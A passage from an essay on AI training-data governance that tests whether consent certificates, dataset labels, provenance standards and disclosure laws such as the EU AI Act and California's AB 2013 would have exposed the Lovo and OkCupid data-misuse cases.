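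Neither a contributor nor a buyer could learn the original purpose of licensed data from any of these statements. Researchers at UCLA and USC tried asking companies directly, using California's privacy law to request their personal information from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. The Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the replies addressed the request for training data. The experts asked the state's privacy agency to confirm that the right to know covers training data.

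### Would these tools have exposed Lovo or OkCupid?

Lovo bought recordings from two voice actors under false pretences, and OkCupid transferred its users' photos to Clarifai. The table shows whether each tool, if it had existed at the time, would have revealed the problem in these cases to an outsider, such as a customer of Lovo or Clarifai.

| Tool | Lovo's recordings | OkCupid's photos |
|---|---|---|
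| Fairly Trained certificate | Unlikely, because Lovo could have submitted Fiverr's standard terms, which allow almost any use | No, because the scheme covers only generative AI |
| Article 42 certificate | Yes, if the auditors had read the chat messages | Only if the auditors had discovered a transfer with no contract or invoice |
| Alliance label or datasheet | Only if Lovo had entered what it really told the actors | Yes, if OkCupid had copied its privacy policy into the form |
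| Content credentials | No, they would show who made the recordings and when | No, they would show at most where each photo came from |
| ISO consent records | Yes, if Lovo had written them honestly or the actors had received copies | Yes, because the users had agreed to a dating service |
| AI Act, Article 10 | No, since voice cloning is not in itself high-risk | Possibly, but only to a regulator, and only if Clarifai's software counted as high-risk |
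| EU public summary | No, since Lovo's model was probably not general-purpose | No, for the same reason |
| California's AB 2013 | Partly, because Lovo would have had to disclose that it bought its data | No, because face recognition is not generative AI |

Most of these tools would have failed against Lovo because Lovo itself would have filled in the forms. A company willing to write "academic research purposes only" to an actor can also write "commercial voice training, with consent" on a label. The receipt is different because the contributor keeps a copy. Sage and Lehrman happened to have something similar in their Fiverr messages, but a proper receipt would also have named the company.

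OkCupid handed over the photos without a contract, so nobody there would have filled in a form documenting consent. Documentation would have made a difference only if someone downstream had refused to do business without it. For example, if a hotel chain considering Clarifai's software in 2015 had insisted on a label for every source of training data, it would have seen OkCupid's name and could have checked the site's privacy policy.

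These tools are therefore better suited to careless companies than to dishonest ones. If an electricity supplier's staff describe their recordings accurately, the vendor and the developer have a fair chance of noticing that training is a new purpose. It is unknown how often that would stop a sale, because no published test of these labels has counted the datasets buyers rejected over consent.

### Would one common standard help?

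In 2024 Longpre and colleagues, several of whom had audited dataset licences, argued that existing tools for documenting consent were failing because each covers only part of the problem and no complete system existed. Content credentials can authenticate a photo, but they carry little other information and work poorly for compilations. Registries and website settings that let people opt out of training usually record only a yes or a no, so an artist cannot agree only to non-commercial research. Developers can also ignore these opt-outs.

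Sources of documentation trade off coverage, detail and accuracy. Common Crawl accurately covers an enormous amount of text but provides little information about it. Hugging Face offers more detail but contains more mistakes. The researchers' own Data Provenance Initiative is detailed and accurate, but it depends on expert labour and covers far fewer datasets.

They proposed combining the existing approaches into one framework that would:

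- work for text, images, audio and video from any source;
- let people verify an entry, or at least judge how reliable it is;
- be structured so that software can search it and combine the terms of different datasets;
- accommodate new kinds of information and the laws of different countries;
- preserve the list of original sources when someone repackages the data.

The last of these would help most with purpose limitation. Suppose a vendor merges calls from an electricity supplier, a bank and a hotel chain, and only the hotel's guests agreed to have their calls used to train speech models. If the records survived the merger, a developer's software could keep the hotel's calls and leave out the rest. At present, the developer must usually accept or reject the whole merged set. The researchers wanted creators, developers, regulators and academics to build the framework together, much as the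 World Wide Web Consortium developed common standards for websites.

The OASIS project comes closest to this so far, and its history supports the researchers' complaint about isolated efforts. Its charter lists about a dozen related projects but omits C2PA and the ISO specification for consent records. A company could adopt all three and still have no standard way to connect a signed recording to the speaker's consent and the dataset's label.

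A common documentation format would not make the entries true, and suppliers could pass on a false purpose as easily as a real one. Longpre and colleagues accept that a bad standard could create "a false sense of security", and that a burdensome one could favour large companies. They also argue that the GDPR matters less for fine-tuning data because such data is generally not personal. That may be right for exam questions written by contractors, but it is wrong for chat logs and recorded calls.

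Their list of useful information includes the uses that "creators" consent to. A standard built to settle copyright disputes could leave out the consent of a person shown in a portrait, as Fairly Trained's certificate does, unless it has a separate entry for the people in the data.

### Do disclosure rules work?

Legislators have relied more on disclosure than on certificates or technical standards. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that current rules suffer from three fallacies, about what developers must disclose, whether anyone enforces the rules, and whether the information changes behaviour.

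To find out whether a company trained on her data, a person would need to submit a name or document and get a yes or no. No current disclosure law provides a way to do this. Knowing that a dataset contains "personal information" does not help her, since nearly every large collection of text contains it.

Consent is even harder to check from outside. Researchers can sometimes show that a model has memorised a passage, but they cannot find out by questioning the model whether the author agreed to the passage's use. Shen and colleagues expect that errors of this kind will be discovered mainly through complaints from consumers, data workers or vendors who know the facts.

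Campaigners for AI transparency often cite American food labels as a model, but enforcement of those labels has been limited. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The agency has many scientists and can test food in a laboratory, whereas a regulator has no equivalent test for a summary of AI training data.

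AB 2013 is weaker still, because it names no enforcement agency. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which a contributor will rarely be able to show. A precise disclosure gives copyright and privacy plaintiffs evidence, so a developer that cares only about cost may prefer a vague statement or none. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013 in court shortly before it took effect.

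Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers will read the disclosures or find a competing model with better practices. They also warn that companies can comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. A developer can similarly state that every dataset may contain personal information.

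Shen and colleagues' criticism is convincing for AB 2013, where the first disclosures look much as they would predict. It is less conclusive about the EU's rules, because the Commission has a standard template and can impose large fines, a power it has had for only a few months. Shen and colleagues would keep disclosure, but they want each law to pursue one clear aim, with a common format, a single website and a regulator that has enough money to check disclosures. They also want disclosures written for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else.

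Past cases of data misuse support that last proposal. Journalists exposed the OkCupid transfer, and people who read Zoom's terms closely started the protest against them. Both groups relied on specific information. If Clarifai had been required to name its sources in 2014, any OkCupid user could have checked that disclosure against the site's privacy policy, without anyone having to disclose the original purpose.

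Disclosure also creates statements that a regulator can hold a company to, as the FTC did with OkCupid's privacy policy. If a developer names its data vendors and states that each of them told contributors about AI training, regulators and contributors can test that claim, which they can't do when the developer publishes nothing about its purchased data.

Developers object that such detail would show competitors which data they value and where they bought it. That is a reasonable argument against publishing every contract, but a weaker one against giving regulators the vendors' names and the original notices in confidence. Longpre and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose, so that they don't face lawsuits for being honest. This protection would need an exception for contributors' claims. Otherwise, a speaker could lose her claim against a company that had deceived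 her as soon as it admitted having recordings of her voice.
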